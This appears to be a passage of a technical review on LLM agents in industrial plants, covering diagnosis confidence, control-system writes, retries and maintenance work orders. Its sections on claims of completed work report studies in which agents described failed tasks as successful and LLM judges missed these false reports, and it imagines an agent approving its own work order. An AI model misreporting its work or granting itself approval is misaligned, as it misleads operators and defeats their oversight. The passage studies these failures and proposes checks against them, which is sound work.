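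*Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) reports a counterexample in which structured prompting, where software gives the model defined fields to fill in, performed stably on both the original and altered questions. This is consistent with the problem lying partly in how models give their answers.

When Constantinides and colleagues let five Llama models search Wikipedia and scientific papers, only one became more accurate, and only slightly. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 48.4%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may know more. Operators' questions are also harder than the test, because someone who asks why P-101 is shaking doesn't provide a list of options. In the July study, even the trained model's accuracy fell from 99% with two options to 82% with five.

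### What engineers made of the reports

In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) observed how engineers use such diagnoses. Their September study took place at Westermo, a Swedish maker of industrial network equipment that tests its devices every night. When a test fails, engineers search the logs of several devices to find out why. The study concerns faults in tests of network devices, but the search for a cause resembles a pump investigation.

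The researchers built two systems with GPT-5.4, one in which a single agent did all the work and one in which a coordinating agent divided it among specialist agents. Both had the same data and produced reports with a root cause, evidence, next steps and an uncalibrated confidence value. Six practitioners rated reports on two real failures. The researchers ran each system 30 times on each failure, for a total of 120 runs.

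Dividing the work among more agents added time and cost without clearly improving quality. The single agent's report was rated higher for the first failure, and the specialists' report was rated higher for the second. The specialists took about 130 seconds, compared with 40 for the single agent, and cost about twice as much.

The practitioners found the confidence value hard to interpret, but wanted low or medium values shown near the top of the report. They preferred the evidence section because relevant log entries helped them even when they rejected the proposed cause. They also warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation. For example, an engineer may never check something that the report describes as normal.

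The single agent also reached the same conclusion more often across repeated runs. But an agent can repeat the same mistake 30 times, so agreement between runs is not a reliable substitute for a confidence value. The study had no independently confirmed causes, so it can't show how often either system was right. It also did not compare how long the agents took with how long engineers need on their own.

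### Claims of completed work

False claims of completion are easier to measure, because a database shows whether a booking or refund exists. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with database records in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Area | Conversations | Failures | Failures reported as success |
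|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

In the airline and retail tasks combined, about one conversation in ten ended with a false report of success. The share was much lower in the telecom tasks, possibly because the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so Advani treats independent checking as a promising defence that needs further testing.

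Having another language model judge an agent's report is a poor substitute for checking the database. None of the five judge models that Advani tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 in spotting false reports, even when given the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence. A simple statistical program that looked for characteristic words reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. Such a program could select reports for a person to review, but it can't confirm that a work order exists.

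Judges are better at detecting false claims of success when they can see the outcome. In *RUIBench* (2026), agents controlled robots and received camera images. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh judge that saw only the final images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had received the same images but did not use this evidence properly.

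Telling the agent about failed actions only slightly reduced the share of failures it reported as success, from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% without increasing the number of completed tasks. These percentages would fit 14, 13 and 12 out of 16 failures, in which case each difference is a single attempt. More generally, a task can fail even when every action succeeds. For example, an agent can create a valid work order for the wrong pump, and the maintenance system will report no error.

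### Asking and abstaining

An agent can avoid some errors by asking a question or declining to act. Lin and colleagues point out that the appropriate response depends on the source of the uncertainty. The table applies their distinctions to the pump.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "P-101" could mean pump A or B | Ask the operator |
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know this bearing's vibration limit | Consult the manual or an engineer |
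| Unreliable data | Two sensors disagree | Take another reading or report the conflict |
| Earlier mistake | The agent misread the date at the start | Go back and repeat the later steps |

A single confidence value of 50% would not show whether the agent should ask the operator or search again. Another search won't reveal which pump the operator meant, and the operator may not know the bearing's limit.

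Letting agents question each other may also help. When Patel and colleagues let specialist agents question the coordinating agent in AssetOpsBench, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, or about ten more of the 141 tasks. For example, if the coordinator requested "the chiller's temperature last week", a specialist could ask which chiller it meant.

The gain put Maverick just ahead of GPT-4.1's 65%, but GPT-4.1's score came from the version without questions. Asking questions probably helps when the coordinator has a detail that it left out. The experiment didn't include questions to human operators, so it doesn't show how often an agent would interrupt them or whether their answers would help.

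An agent abstains when it refuses or asks for clarification instead of taking an action that the evidence does not justify. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of office and service tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and abstain on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or conflicting records. An agent earns a point only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random scores at most 25%.

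Of the 17 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. How well a model completed tasks had little connection with how well it held back, so plant operators can't assume that a more capable model will stop when it should. Language models generated the tasks and helped to score them, although human reviewers judged at least 94% of a sample of the tasks to be well designed.

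Some agents acted first and abstained afterwards. For example, an agent cancels a flight before discovering that it can't book the replacement. In a plant, an agent might stop P-101 and then find that the standby pump is under repair. It could report this honestly, but the compressor would already have lost its cooling. A confidence value in the final report comes too late, so an agent has to make these checks before it acts.

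An agent can also refuse too often. If it answers every question about P-101 with "insufficient data", engineers gain nothing from it. It is more useful when it states what is missing. In the AssetOpsBench task about the idle chiller, for example, the agent has to explain why a forecast is impossible.

### Listing rival causes

A list of possible causes can stop an agent from settling on the first one, but only if it also includes the evidence that would distinguish them. Suppose past cases of high vibration on pumps like P-101 had the causes below. The agent then finds that the suction pressure is normal, which is unusual during cavitation. The figures are invented.

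| Cause | Share of past cases | Chance of normal suction pressure | Share after this finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 40% | 95% | 55% |
| Misaligned shafts | 30% | 95% | 41% |
| Cavitation | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The last column is the product of the two percentages in each row, divided by the sum of the three products. The normal pressure reading nearly rules out cavitation, but it doesn't help distinguish a worn bearing from misaligned shafts because it is equally likely with both. An agent that reported "worn bearing, 95%" would ignore a cause that is almost as likely. The useful next step is an alignment check or a more detailed vibration measurement.

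The July study offers some support for working by elimination. The trained model correctly answered 90% of questions about irrelevant options and 84% of questions about the most relevant one. For the search method, the figures were 80% and 59%. Each cause on a list still needs evidence for or against it.

Telling a reviewing model to look for faults can also reduce over-confidence. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models to find bugs before estimating success, the share of failed repairs that the models gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. These reviews cost about twice as much.

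For GPT-5.2-Codex, the critical review lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, far lower than the critical review did. But the original estimates hardly distinguished good repairs from bad ones, and this kind of correction can't add that information. It makes the average estimate match the actual success rate without showing which repairs to reject. The critical review may have added some information for the other two models, but the sample was too small to be sure.

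### Checking claims against records

The most direct way to prevent false reports of completed work is to have ordinary software write the confirmation instead of the model. After the agent requests a work order, the software can query the maintenance system and report the order number, equipment, job and status. If it finds no order, it shows the user a failure, regardless of what the agent wrote. The software should compare these fields with the user's request as well as the agent's tool call, because if the agent enters P-101B by mistake, the order will still match the tool call.

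When an agent diagnoses a worn bearing, software can confirm that the cited readings exist, but only an inspection can show whether the bearing is worn. Plants can record each diagnosis with its stated confidence and later add what the technician found. Those results would show whether diagnoses given with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time or only 70%, and software could adjust the stated confidence accordingly.

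Training can also reduce over-confidence. Xuan and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and penalised confident mistakes, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. The tests used general questions, so a plant would still need to check the figures against its own results.

Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within ten percentage points requires roughly 60 inspected diagnoses. At a site with five bearing failures a year, collecting that many would take far longer than most models stay in use. Pooling results from similar pumps would speed this up, but a new model or new instructions could make the old results misleading. Technicians also need to inspect some pumps that the agent reports as healthy. Otherwise, the records will contain its false alarms but few of the faults it missed.

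## Commands sent to control systems

A PLC starts to act on a setpoint in its next cycle, a fraction of a second after receiving it. Engineers therefore have much less time to catch a wrong setpoint than a wrong diagnosis, which they can check before anyone acts on it.

### From instruction to physical effect

When an operator changes a setpoint through an LLM agent, each step can go wrong without an error message. Suppose pump P-101 has a flow setpoint of 40 m³ per hour, and the operator types, "Set the flow on P-101 to 50." The agent's tool call reaches the PLC as an OPC UA write request, and the PLC speeds up the motor until the flow meter reads 50.

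| Step | What has to be right | Example of a silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The tag belongs to the intended machine | The value goes to P-101B instead of P-101A |
| Value | The number matches the instruction | The agent writes 5 instead of 50 |
| Unit | The agent and the PLC use the same unit | The PLC expects litres per second, so 50 means 180 m³ per hour |
| Data type | The variable can hold the number | The adapter cuts 12.6 to 12 to fit a whole-number variable |
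| Controller mode | The PLC is using the setpoint | The pump is in manual mode |
| Acceptance | The value reaches the PLC unchanged | The server lowers 50 to its limit of 45 |
| Movement | The motor or valve responds | A valve sticks |
| Process response | The flow changes as expected | The motor speeds up, but a clogged filter holds the flow down |

The OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write*, which defines write requests in OPC UA, requires a server to reject a value of the wrong type, such as text for a numerical variable. But a write request has no field for a unit, so the server can't check whether the agent meant litres per second or cubic metres per hour.

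The PLC follows its setpoint only in automatic mode, which is easy to overlook. In manual mode, an operator sets the pump speed directly and many controllers ignore the setpoint, so writing 50 changes the stored value but not the speed. The pump may then speed up hours later, when someone switches it back to automatic and nobody remembers the new setpoint. A tool can prevent this by reading the mode first and blocking the write if the pump is in manual.

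When an instruction requires several writes, the agent must also send them in the right order. On the spray-coating machine that Hofmann and colleagues connected to a language model, the request "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed" led to two function calls, first to raise the speed and then to start the robot. If the order were reversed, the robot would start coating at the old speed.

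If a client puts several writes into one OPC UA request, the standard doesn't define the order in which the server processes them. Some can also succeed while others fail, and the client is responsible for undoing the ones that succeeded. If an agent uses one request to increase both the feed to a heat-producing reactor and the flow of cooling water, and only the feed change succeeds, the reactor produces more heat without more cooling. It is safer to send the cooling command first and confirm that the flow has increased before raising the feed.

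### What an accepted write confirms

A server can accept a write without setting the requested value or confirming that the equipment received it. The OPC Foundation's *7.38.2 Common StatusCodes* lists a code for each case. "Good_Clamped" means that the server accepted the value but limited it, for example by storing 45 when the agent wrote 50. "Good_CompletesAsynchronously" can mean that the server passed the value to an intermediate system without confirmation that the device was updated. An adapter that reduces every code to success or failure would report both as successes because their names begin with "Good", and the agent could then tell the operator that the setpoint is 50 when it is 45.

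Even when the server verifies a write, it confirms only that the device received the value. In the gas turbine trip that Fu and Gabriel replayed, for example, the bleed valve did not move when its command changed. The turbine's ordinary control system sent that command, but a command from an agent would have had the same result.

Readback means reading a value again after writing it. It confirms different things depending on which value the software reads. In the example below, an agent has commanded a valve on P-101's outlet to move from 60% to 40% open, but the valve is stuck.

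| Value read after the command | Reading | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Command stored on the server | 40% | The server has the new number |
| Output signal of the PLC | 40% | The PLC is sending the command to the valve |
| Position sensor on the valve | 60% | The valve has not moved |
| Flow through the pipe | Unchanged | The process has not responded |

After an agent commands a valve to close, the easiest check is to read back the variable it wrote, but this gives the least evidence that the valve moved. The valve's position sensor gives better evidence, although it can also fail. Flow is harder to interpret because a PLC that is holding the flow at a setpoint may speed up the pump as the valve closes, which keeps the flow the same.

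An agent that checks equipment too soon after sending a command might report a fault or send the command again. For example, a valve that takes 30 seconds to close from 60% to 40% open will still be about 53% open after ten seconds. The tool therefore needs an expected response time for each piece of equipment.

Readback also can't reveal that the agent misunderstood the operator. If the operator asks for a lower speed and the agent writes a higher one, the readback still matches the value the agent wrote.

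### Calls that report success but move nothing

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* tests whether agents notice when a successful call has no physical effect. In its simulated factory, a conveyor links six modules that place wooden blocks on a plate, inspect the product and deliver it. Each machine offers skills, such as moving a plate or inserting a block, as OPC UA methods. All the agents use Google's Gemma4:31B.

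The study compared three designs. In the first, a single agent controlled every machine. In the second, a central agent ran the conveyor and directed a specialist agent for each module. The third had only specialists, which sent messages to each other. Each design attempted each of nine tasks ten times.

In the six tasks without a hidden fault, 179 of the 180 runs succeeded. The other three tasks gave very different results.

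| Hidden fault | Central agent and specialists | Specialists only | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module supplies only defective blocks | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Insert" reports success but places no block | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Move" reports success but the plate stays put | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

No design handled all three faults well. The central agent recognised the blocked conveyor section and sent plates the other way round. With the defective blocks, it kept sending plates between assembly and inspection, and in most runs it never tried the other assembly module. Even its two successful runs needed 258 and 292 tool calls, whereas an agent that knew about the fault in advance would need 18. The extra calls used only time and computing in a simulation, but on a real line, hundreds of attempts could waste material or wear out a jammed machine.

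Before each model run, software gave the agents the current position of every plate. Without this information, the single agent solved the conveyor fault in two of ten runs instead of four. The simulation reports a change only when a plate actually moves, so the positions it supplied were always correct. In a real factory, sensors would have to supply them. If software instead updated a plate's position whenever a move call reported success, the recorded position would be wrong whenever that report was false.

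### Relative changes and repeated commands

"Raise the flow by 10" has at least two meanings. If the setpoint is 40 m³ per hour, adding 10 m³ per hour gives 50, and adding 10% gives 44. The starting point can also be unclear. If the setpoint is 40 but the measured flow is 38, an operator looking at the flow meter may expect 48.

Another drawback of percentages is that equal steps up and down don't cancel out. Raising 40 by 10% gives 44, and lowering 44 by 10% gives 39.6.

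A relative command can also take effect twice. Suppose an agent's software tells the PLC to add 5 to a setpoint of 60. The PLC does so, but the network loses its reply. Client software waits only a limited time for a reply, such as the five-second default for an OPC UA write function described in a manual from the automation supplier Beckhoff. If the agent's software resends the command after that time, the PLC adds 5 again and the setpoint becomes 70 instead of 65.

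| Time | Event | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The client sends "add 5" | 60 |
| 14:00:01 | The PLC adds 5, but the reply gets lost | 65 |
| 14:00:05 | The client stops waiting and reports a timeout | 65 |
| 14:00:06 | The client sends "add 5" again | 70 |

If a command to raise a setpoint by 5 times out, the client has no confirmation of whether it worked. Suppose the command did raise the setpoint from 60 to 65, but the agent sends it again. The second command succeeds, so the agent reports an increase of 5 when the setpoint has risen by 10. A readback may also miss the error. If the software compares the setpoint with its value just before the second attempt, it finds the expected increase from 65 to 70.

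Absolute values solve both problems in this example. Ordinary software can read the current setpoint, calculate the new one and show the operator "P-101 flow setpoint: from 40 to 50 m³ per hour". An operator who wanted 44 can correct it. If the client sends "set to 65" twice, the setpoint is still 65.

Repeating an absolute command can overwrite a later change. If a command raises a setpoint from 60 to 65 and an operator then lowers it to 55, a retry raises it back to 65. Adding a condition to the command prevents this. If the command is "set to 65 if the setpoint is still 60", a retry has no effect when the current value is 65 or 55. The software can then read the setpoint to find out which value it has. The PLC has to check the condition and change the value in one operation, because otherwise someone could change the setpoint between the two steps. An ordinary OPC UA write request has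 no field for such a condition, so engineers would have to program it, for example as a method that the client can call.

Some actions cannot be written as absolute commands. For example, dispensing 20 litres of a chemical twice gives 40 litres. A request identifier can prevent the second dose. The client attaches a unique number to the command, and the receiving system stores that number with the result. If the same number arrives again, the system returns the stored result without dispensing again.

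The receiving system can recognize a retry only if the retry carries the same identifier as the original command. If the model reacts to a timeout by writing a new tool call, and the software gives every call a new identifier, the receiving system will treat the retry as a separate command. The software should therefore handle retries itself and attach the identifier to the operator's instruction instead of the tool call.

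### Errors on a laboratory controller

Hofmann and colleagues provide the clearest error rates for language models that write to a real PLC. In their October 2025 study, the models had three tools. "Read" fetches a value, "write" replaces it, and "adjust" changes it by an amount or a percentage. The adjust tool does the arithmetic, so the model only has to supply the change.

Five models received the same 50 commands, each of which changed one to four of the controller's variables. A command counted as correct only if every affected variable had the right value afterwards. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 right, GPT-5 mini got 49, and the open-weight models gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32b got 45 each. With only 50 commands, these differences are too small to rank the models. A score of 48 is compatible with a long-run accuracy from about 86% to 99%.

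The 15 failed commands contained 16 errors, because GPT-5 made two on one command.

| Error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 9 | "Reduce speed by 10" raised the speed by 10 |
| Repeated execution | 3 | "Increase speed by 20" raised it by 40 |
| Misread verb | 2 | "Drop motorspeed 5" set the speed to 5 |
| Wrong tool | 1 | "Adjust motorspeed to 30" raised it by 30 |
| Question to the user | 1 | GPT-5 mini asked whether it had understood correctly |

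Four of the five models failed on the same command. One was marked wrong because it asked a question instead of executing the command directly, though in a plant that might have been the best response. The other three changed a value wrongly.

The sign errors result partly from the tool's design. To lower the speed, the model had to pass a negative number, and it sometimes left out the minus sign. Separate "increase" and "decrease" tools that accept only positive numbers would remove that mistake, although a model could still pick the wrong tool. Hofmann and colleagues conclude more generally that tool design matters, since even large models misinterpreted the tools, but they did not test an alternative design.

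The repeated executions did not involve a timeout. The models probably misread the result of the first call and repeated it. An identifier for each instruction could have prevented this, but an identifier for each tool call would not have, because the second call would have received a new one.

If GPT-5 succeeded on 96% of commands and its errors were independent, it would complete 20 commands without a mistake only 44% of the time. An uncorrected mistake can also affect later commands. After the sign error, the speed was 20 units higher than it should have been, and a later "increase by 5" would start from that wrong value. The scoring counted the later command as correct if the change itself was right. In a plant, the accumulated error would remain until someone noticed it or wrote an absolute value.

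In the test, the researchers logged the values in the PLC but did not measure the movement of any equipment. They also did not test how often people make mistakes with the touch screen that the agent would replace. On the spray-coating machine, they used Qwen3-VL 8B, a smaller model than either open-weight model on the rig, and reported no error rate for it. The model composes the machine's spoken confirmation, "I increased the speed by 20% and started the process", from the result of the function calls while the robot is still working.

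### Tests of the connecting software

*IndustriConnect* tests the adapters that connect a model to industrial equipment, but the tests don't include a model. The researchers wrote fixed sequences of tool calls and ran them against mock devices, which are programs on the same computer that imitate equipment. The adapters cover OPC UA, Modbus (an older protocol that stores values in numbered registers) and MQTT (a protocol that distributes messages through a central broker).

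The 870 runs contained 2,820 tool calls. All 480 normal runs succeeded, including those that wrote a value and read it back. In another 210 runs, the researchers sent at least one faulty input, such as text for a numerical variable or the address of a register that doesn't exist. The adapters refused the faulty input every time and returned a failure flag and a category such as "illegal address". An agent could use the category to decide whether to correct the address or the value, but the researchers didn't test whether a model would do so.

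The adapter refused one faulty input, the number 70,000, for a Modbus register that holds values from 0 to 65,535. Software that dropped the excess binary digits would have written 4,464 without warning. However, the check enforces only the limits of the data type, so it would accept 5,000 for a register that stores a valve position in percent. Engineers would have to add process limits for each variable.

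The adapters also have a setting that blocks all writes, and they rejected a write when the researchers turned this setting on. Permissions determine which users and agents may write.

The remaining runs tested heavy use and restarts. One test restarted the MQTT broker during a task and retried one second later. All ten runs failed because the adapter had not yet reconnected. With a three-second wait, the adapter recovered in all trials. An agent that retries immediately after an outage could conclude that the equipment is broken.

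The perfect scores in the normal runs aren't comparable with the 90% to 98% on Hofmann and colleagues' rig. In *IndustriConnect*, the researchers chose every tool and argument, whereas all the errors on the rig came from choosing tools or arguments. The tests also left out OPC UA method calls because the mock device did not handle them reliably.

### Checking an action before sending it

A tool can check the model's proposed commands and send back any that break a rule. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tried this with two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan. The model had to hold their average temperature at a target by setting each heater's power between 0 and 0.3 watts.

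One check tested whether the proposed power would bring the average temperature closer to the target, and a second tested whether the power was within the limits. After a failed check, the problem was passed to another model run, which proposed new values. If the attempts ran out, the software applied the best action available, even one that had not passed the checks.

The checks themselves can contain unit errors. One line of the instructions for the power check gives the upper limit as 30, without a unit. This probably means 30% of the heater's full output of 1 watt, or 0.3 watts. If the 30 were read as watts, the limit would be 100 times too high.

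The researchers compared the models with a PID controller, the standard method for holding a temperature or flow steady. It sets its output as

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where e is the current difference from the target, and engineers choose the three constants to suit the process. The controller therefore responds to the present error, its accumulation over time and how fast it is changing.

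| Controller | Average error, real heaters | Average error, simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 degrees | 0.21 degrees |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 degrees | 0.62 degrees |

GPT-3.5's average error was 35% larger on the real heaters and almost three times as large in the simulation, although the study's summary describes the performance as similar. The simulation also gave the model an advantage, because it paused the heaters while the model worked. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models had larger errors than GPT-3.5 did in simulation, from 0.82 to 2.12 degrees.

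On the real heaters, the model took an average of 34 seconds to decide, with a range of 11 to 73 seconds. The heaters stayed at their previous power during that time. By the time the model received a correction, the temperature had changed, and the mismatch led to further rounds of correction.

The models also made mistakes in physics. In one case, a model gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter. In another, it ignored the heat that the heaters lose to the air. When Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's forecast with the heat equation, the equation gave 306.2 kelvin after 30 seconds and the model predicted 309.5. A check that relies on such a forecast can approve a bad command or reject a good one.

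A second experiment tested planning without any equipment. The models had to find a permitted route from a fault state to normal operation on a map of up to 25 states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found one within five corrections, while a small Llama model found one on only 30% of the largest maps. Models often repeated an invalid route after a correction. Ordinary search software solves this kind of problem exactly, so a plant with a complete map doesn't need a language model for it.

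*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the models' own forecasts with a simulation of the plant. Monitoring software first identifies a fault. One model run then selects a state in which the plant can keep operating, and another proposes commands to reach it. The software simulates the commands with the fault present and checks the result against fixed rules. The commands must comply with interlocks and operating limits, must not move equipment too fast, and must restore stable operation in time. If they fail, the software sends the model the rule they broke. If no proposal passes within the set limit, a fixed fallback takes over.

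The researchers tested the model on two simulated plants. One mixes liquids from several tanks, and the model switches pumps and valves on or off. The other is a chemical reactor under PID control, for which the model proposes new setpoints.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant, weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing plant, faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
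| Mixing plant, three other faults | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Reactor, deposits that reduce cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor, weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The study gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing plant, although the listed faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten runs probably had no fault. Of the 50 runs with faults, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41, or 82%.

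GPT-4o-mini never left out a necessary pump or valve, but with the weakened pump, it switched on the main pump even though the plan had ruled that pump out. A simple safeguard could be for the tool to offer the model only the equipment permitted in the state the plan has selected.

Whether corrections helped depended on the model. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections and succeeded in every run. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs without any correction and failed in all six runs where it needed one. A failure in the reactor test means that the checks worked and the fallback took over from the agent, so the reactor may have stayed in operation.

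A full run took 33 to 52 seconds on average, although a single model call took only two or three. Vyas and colleagues consider the run time acceptable for processes that change slowly, but not for those that need a response within milliseconds. They did not compare the agents with conventional fault-handling software, so it is unclear whether the language model improves on a programmed response. Both models are much older than the study.

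### Which wrong commands get through

The table shows the first check that can catch each wrong command if the check uses current readings. An old reading can make an unsafe command look safe.

| Wrong command | First check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| 70,000 for a register that holds at most 65,535 | Data type limit |
| A flow setpoint of 500 for a pump that delivers at most 150 | Process limit |
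| Starting the pump with its suction valve shut | Interlock |
| More feed for a reactor whose cooling valve is stuck | Simulation, if it includes the stuck valve |
| 44 instead of 50 | None |
| Raising the flow by 10 instead of lowering it | None, unless a check knows the intended direction |
| Adding 5 twice | None, unless the command has a condition or an identifier |
| The right setpoint for the wrong pump | None |

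Range checks take little effort to add and work well for absurd values. Interlocks catch combinations that engineers know to be dangerous, whatever value the agent sends. The factory software in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* applies similar rules before the agent chooses a call. It removes calls that are physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a plate that is not in the inspection module, but this filter depends on correct information about where the plates are.

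Simulation can reveal harm that develops over time, such as a reactor that overheats ten minutes after a permitted change. It covers only what its builders modelled, which is its main weakness. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check a response to a new kind of fault, and that sensor noise or differences between the model and the plant would require wider safety margins. Building and maintaining an accurate simulation is also a lot of work for a single pump.

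The commands in the last four rows are valid and may be safe. Flows of 44 and 50 are both within every limit. The checks compare a command with the equipment's limits, but one of these values is wrong only because the operator did not intend it. All the wrong changes that Hofmann and colleagues describe are of this kind, except any that took a value past a limit.

A check can catch some of these errors if it has a separate record of what the command is meant to achieve. The temperature check on the laboratory heaters would reject a command that moved the average away from the target. For P-101, software could block any command that raises the value when the operator's message contains words such as "reduce" or "lower". This would address the most common error on the rig, but nobody appears to have tested it, and a simple word list would miss unusual phrasing. Asking the same model to state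 the aim helps less, because a model that misunderstood the instruction would probably state the wrong aim too.

Limiting the size of each change reduces the damage from a wrong command but doesn't identify the error. If the tool allows the flow to change by at most 5 m³/h per command, an agent that confuses "lower" with "raise" moves it from 40 to 45 m³/h instead of 35, and the operator has time to notice before the next step. Where a wrong but permitted flow could injure someone, the plant also needs a safety instrumented system as a last barrier.

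## Work orders and ERP transactions

A wrong work order doesn't affect a pump until a person or another program acts on it, so there is more time to correct it than there is to correct a wrong setpoint. But maintenance and ERP systems act on many entries automatically, and a false record can mislead engineers for years after the order closes.

### From warning to closed order

Suppose vibration on P-101A rises and an agent creates a work order to replace the bearing. Each entry in the order triggers an action.

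| Entry | For P-101A | What follows | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment number | P-101A | Technicians isolate and open this pump | P-101B, so they dismantle a healthy pump |
| Failure code | Bearing wear | The failure enters the pump's statistics | "Seal leak" |
| Priority | Within a week | The job gets a place in the schedule | "Emergency", which leads to overtime and express freight |
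| Job plan | Replace bearing | Technicians get a list of steps and precautions | A plan for inspection only |
| Parts | One 6309 bearing | The storeroom sets one aside | One 6310 bearing |
| Labour | Two people for three hours | The planner blocks their time | 30 hours, which delays other jobs |
| Approval | Planner releases the order | Work and spending can begin | The agent sets the status to "approved" itself |
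| Completion | Findings and hours worked | The order closes and joins the history | The order closes while the bearing is still in the storeroom |

The ERP system handles the parts and the money. Typically, releasing a work order reserves a bearing from stock. If too few remain, the ERP system proposes a purchase, which a buyer or an automatic rule turns into an order to a supplier. When the technician collects the bearing, the system posts its cost to the work order. It also posts the cost of labour there. With a €400 bearing and six hours of labour at €60 an hour, the job costs €760.

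A single wrong digit in a part number can have physical consequences. The 6309 and 6310 are both standard bearings, but the 6309 fits a 45 mm shaft and the 6310 a 50 mm shaft. If a work order lists a 6310 for a pump that needs a 6309, the storeroom issues it, and the technicians discover the mistake after they have taken the pump apart.

A work order with the wrong priority can take technicians away from other jobs for a false emergency, or leave a real emergency in the backlog until the equipment fails.

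### One alarm, 24 orders

Suppose the vibration alarm on P-101A repeats every hour until someone fixes the pump. Each alarm starts a new agent run, which diagnoses a worn bearing and creates a work order. The run doesn't check for open orders, so after a day there are 24 work orders for the same bearing.

The storeroom has three bearings. The first three orders reserve them, and the other 21 trigger purchases worth €8,400. The schedule contains 144 hours of work for a job that takes six. Every order has the right pump, failure code and part number, so someone checking the entries individually would find nothing wrong.

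Software can prevent duplicate work orders by searching for an open order before it creates one. Each time it finds an order for the same pump and alarm, it adds the time of the new alarm to that order as a note, so the result is one order with 23 notes.

Searching for existing work orders by alarm avoids two errors. If the search matches only on the pump, a seal leak could be treated as a duplicate of the bearing order. If it also requires the same failure code, an agent that diagnoses a worn bearing at 14:00 and misaligned shafts at 15:00 will create two orders for one problem. When a different alarm comes from the same pump, the software can show the planner both and let the planner decide whether they belong together.

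Two agent runs can search for an open work order at the same moment, find none, and each create one. To prevent this, the database must either search and create in one operation or reject a second open order for the same pump and alarm. A new alarm after the repair is complete needs a new order, because the repair may have failed.

Most alarms in the process plants that Löwenmark and colleagues describe are uninformative, so an agent that turned every alarm into a work order would create mostly needless work.

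### Transactions that stop halfway

A repair often needs entries in both the maintenance system and the ERP system. Within one database, software can group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. Changes that span two separate systems usually lack this protection, so a failure between steps leaves the job half recorded.

| Time | Step | Maintenance system | ERP system |
|---|---|---|---|
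| 14:00:00 | Create the work order | Order 5001 | No entry |
| 14:00:02 | Reserve a bearing | Order 5001 | One bearing reserved |
| 14:00:04 | Order a seal; the reply gets lost | Order 5001 | One bearing reserved, one seal on order |
| 14:00:34 | The agent starts again from the beginning | Orders 5001 and 5002 | Two bearings reserved, two seals on order |

The agent may report order 5002 as the only one, because that was the attempt in which every step succeeded.

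Ordinary software can avoid the second order by keeping a list of completed steps and resuming at the first unconfirmed one. It can also give the seal request an identifier such as "5001-seal", as it would for a control command, so that a repeated request returns the existing purchase. If the job can't go ahead, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order, first cancelling the seal order and then releasing the bearing.

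Request identifiers don't help with the hourly alarm. Each alarm is a new event with its own identifier, so the ERP system would correctly treat the 24 requests as different. A plant needs identifiers to handle retries, and it also needs a search for open orders before a new one is created.

### False records in the history

Engineers use closed work orders to decide how often a pump needs maintenance. A common measure is the mean time between failures, which is operating time divided by the number of failures. If P-101A runs 8,000 hours in a year and fails twice, the result is 4,000 hours.

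If someone closes the 23 duplicate orders as completed repairs instead of cancelling them, the history contains 25 failures and the mean time falls to 320 hours. A planner who schedules service at half the mean time would then service the pump every 160 hours of operation, about once a week, instead of every 2,000. An interval that short would attract attention. A single false failure is harder to spot, but it still reduces the mean time by a third, to 2,667 hours.

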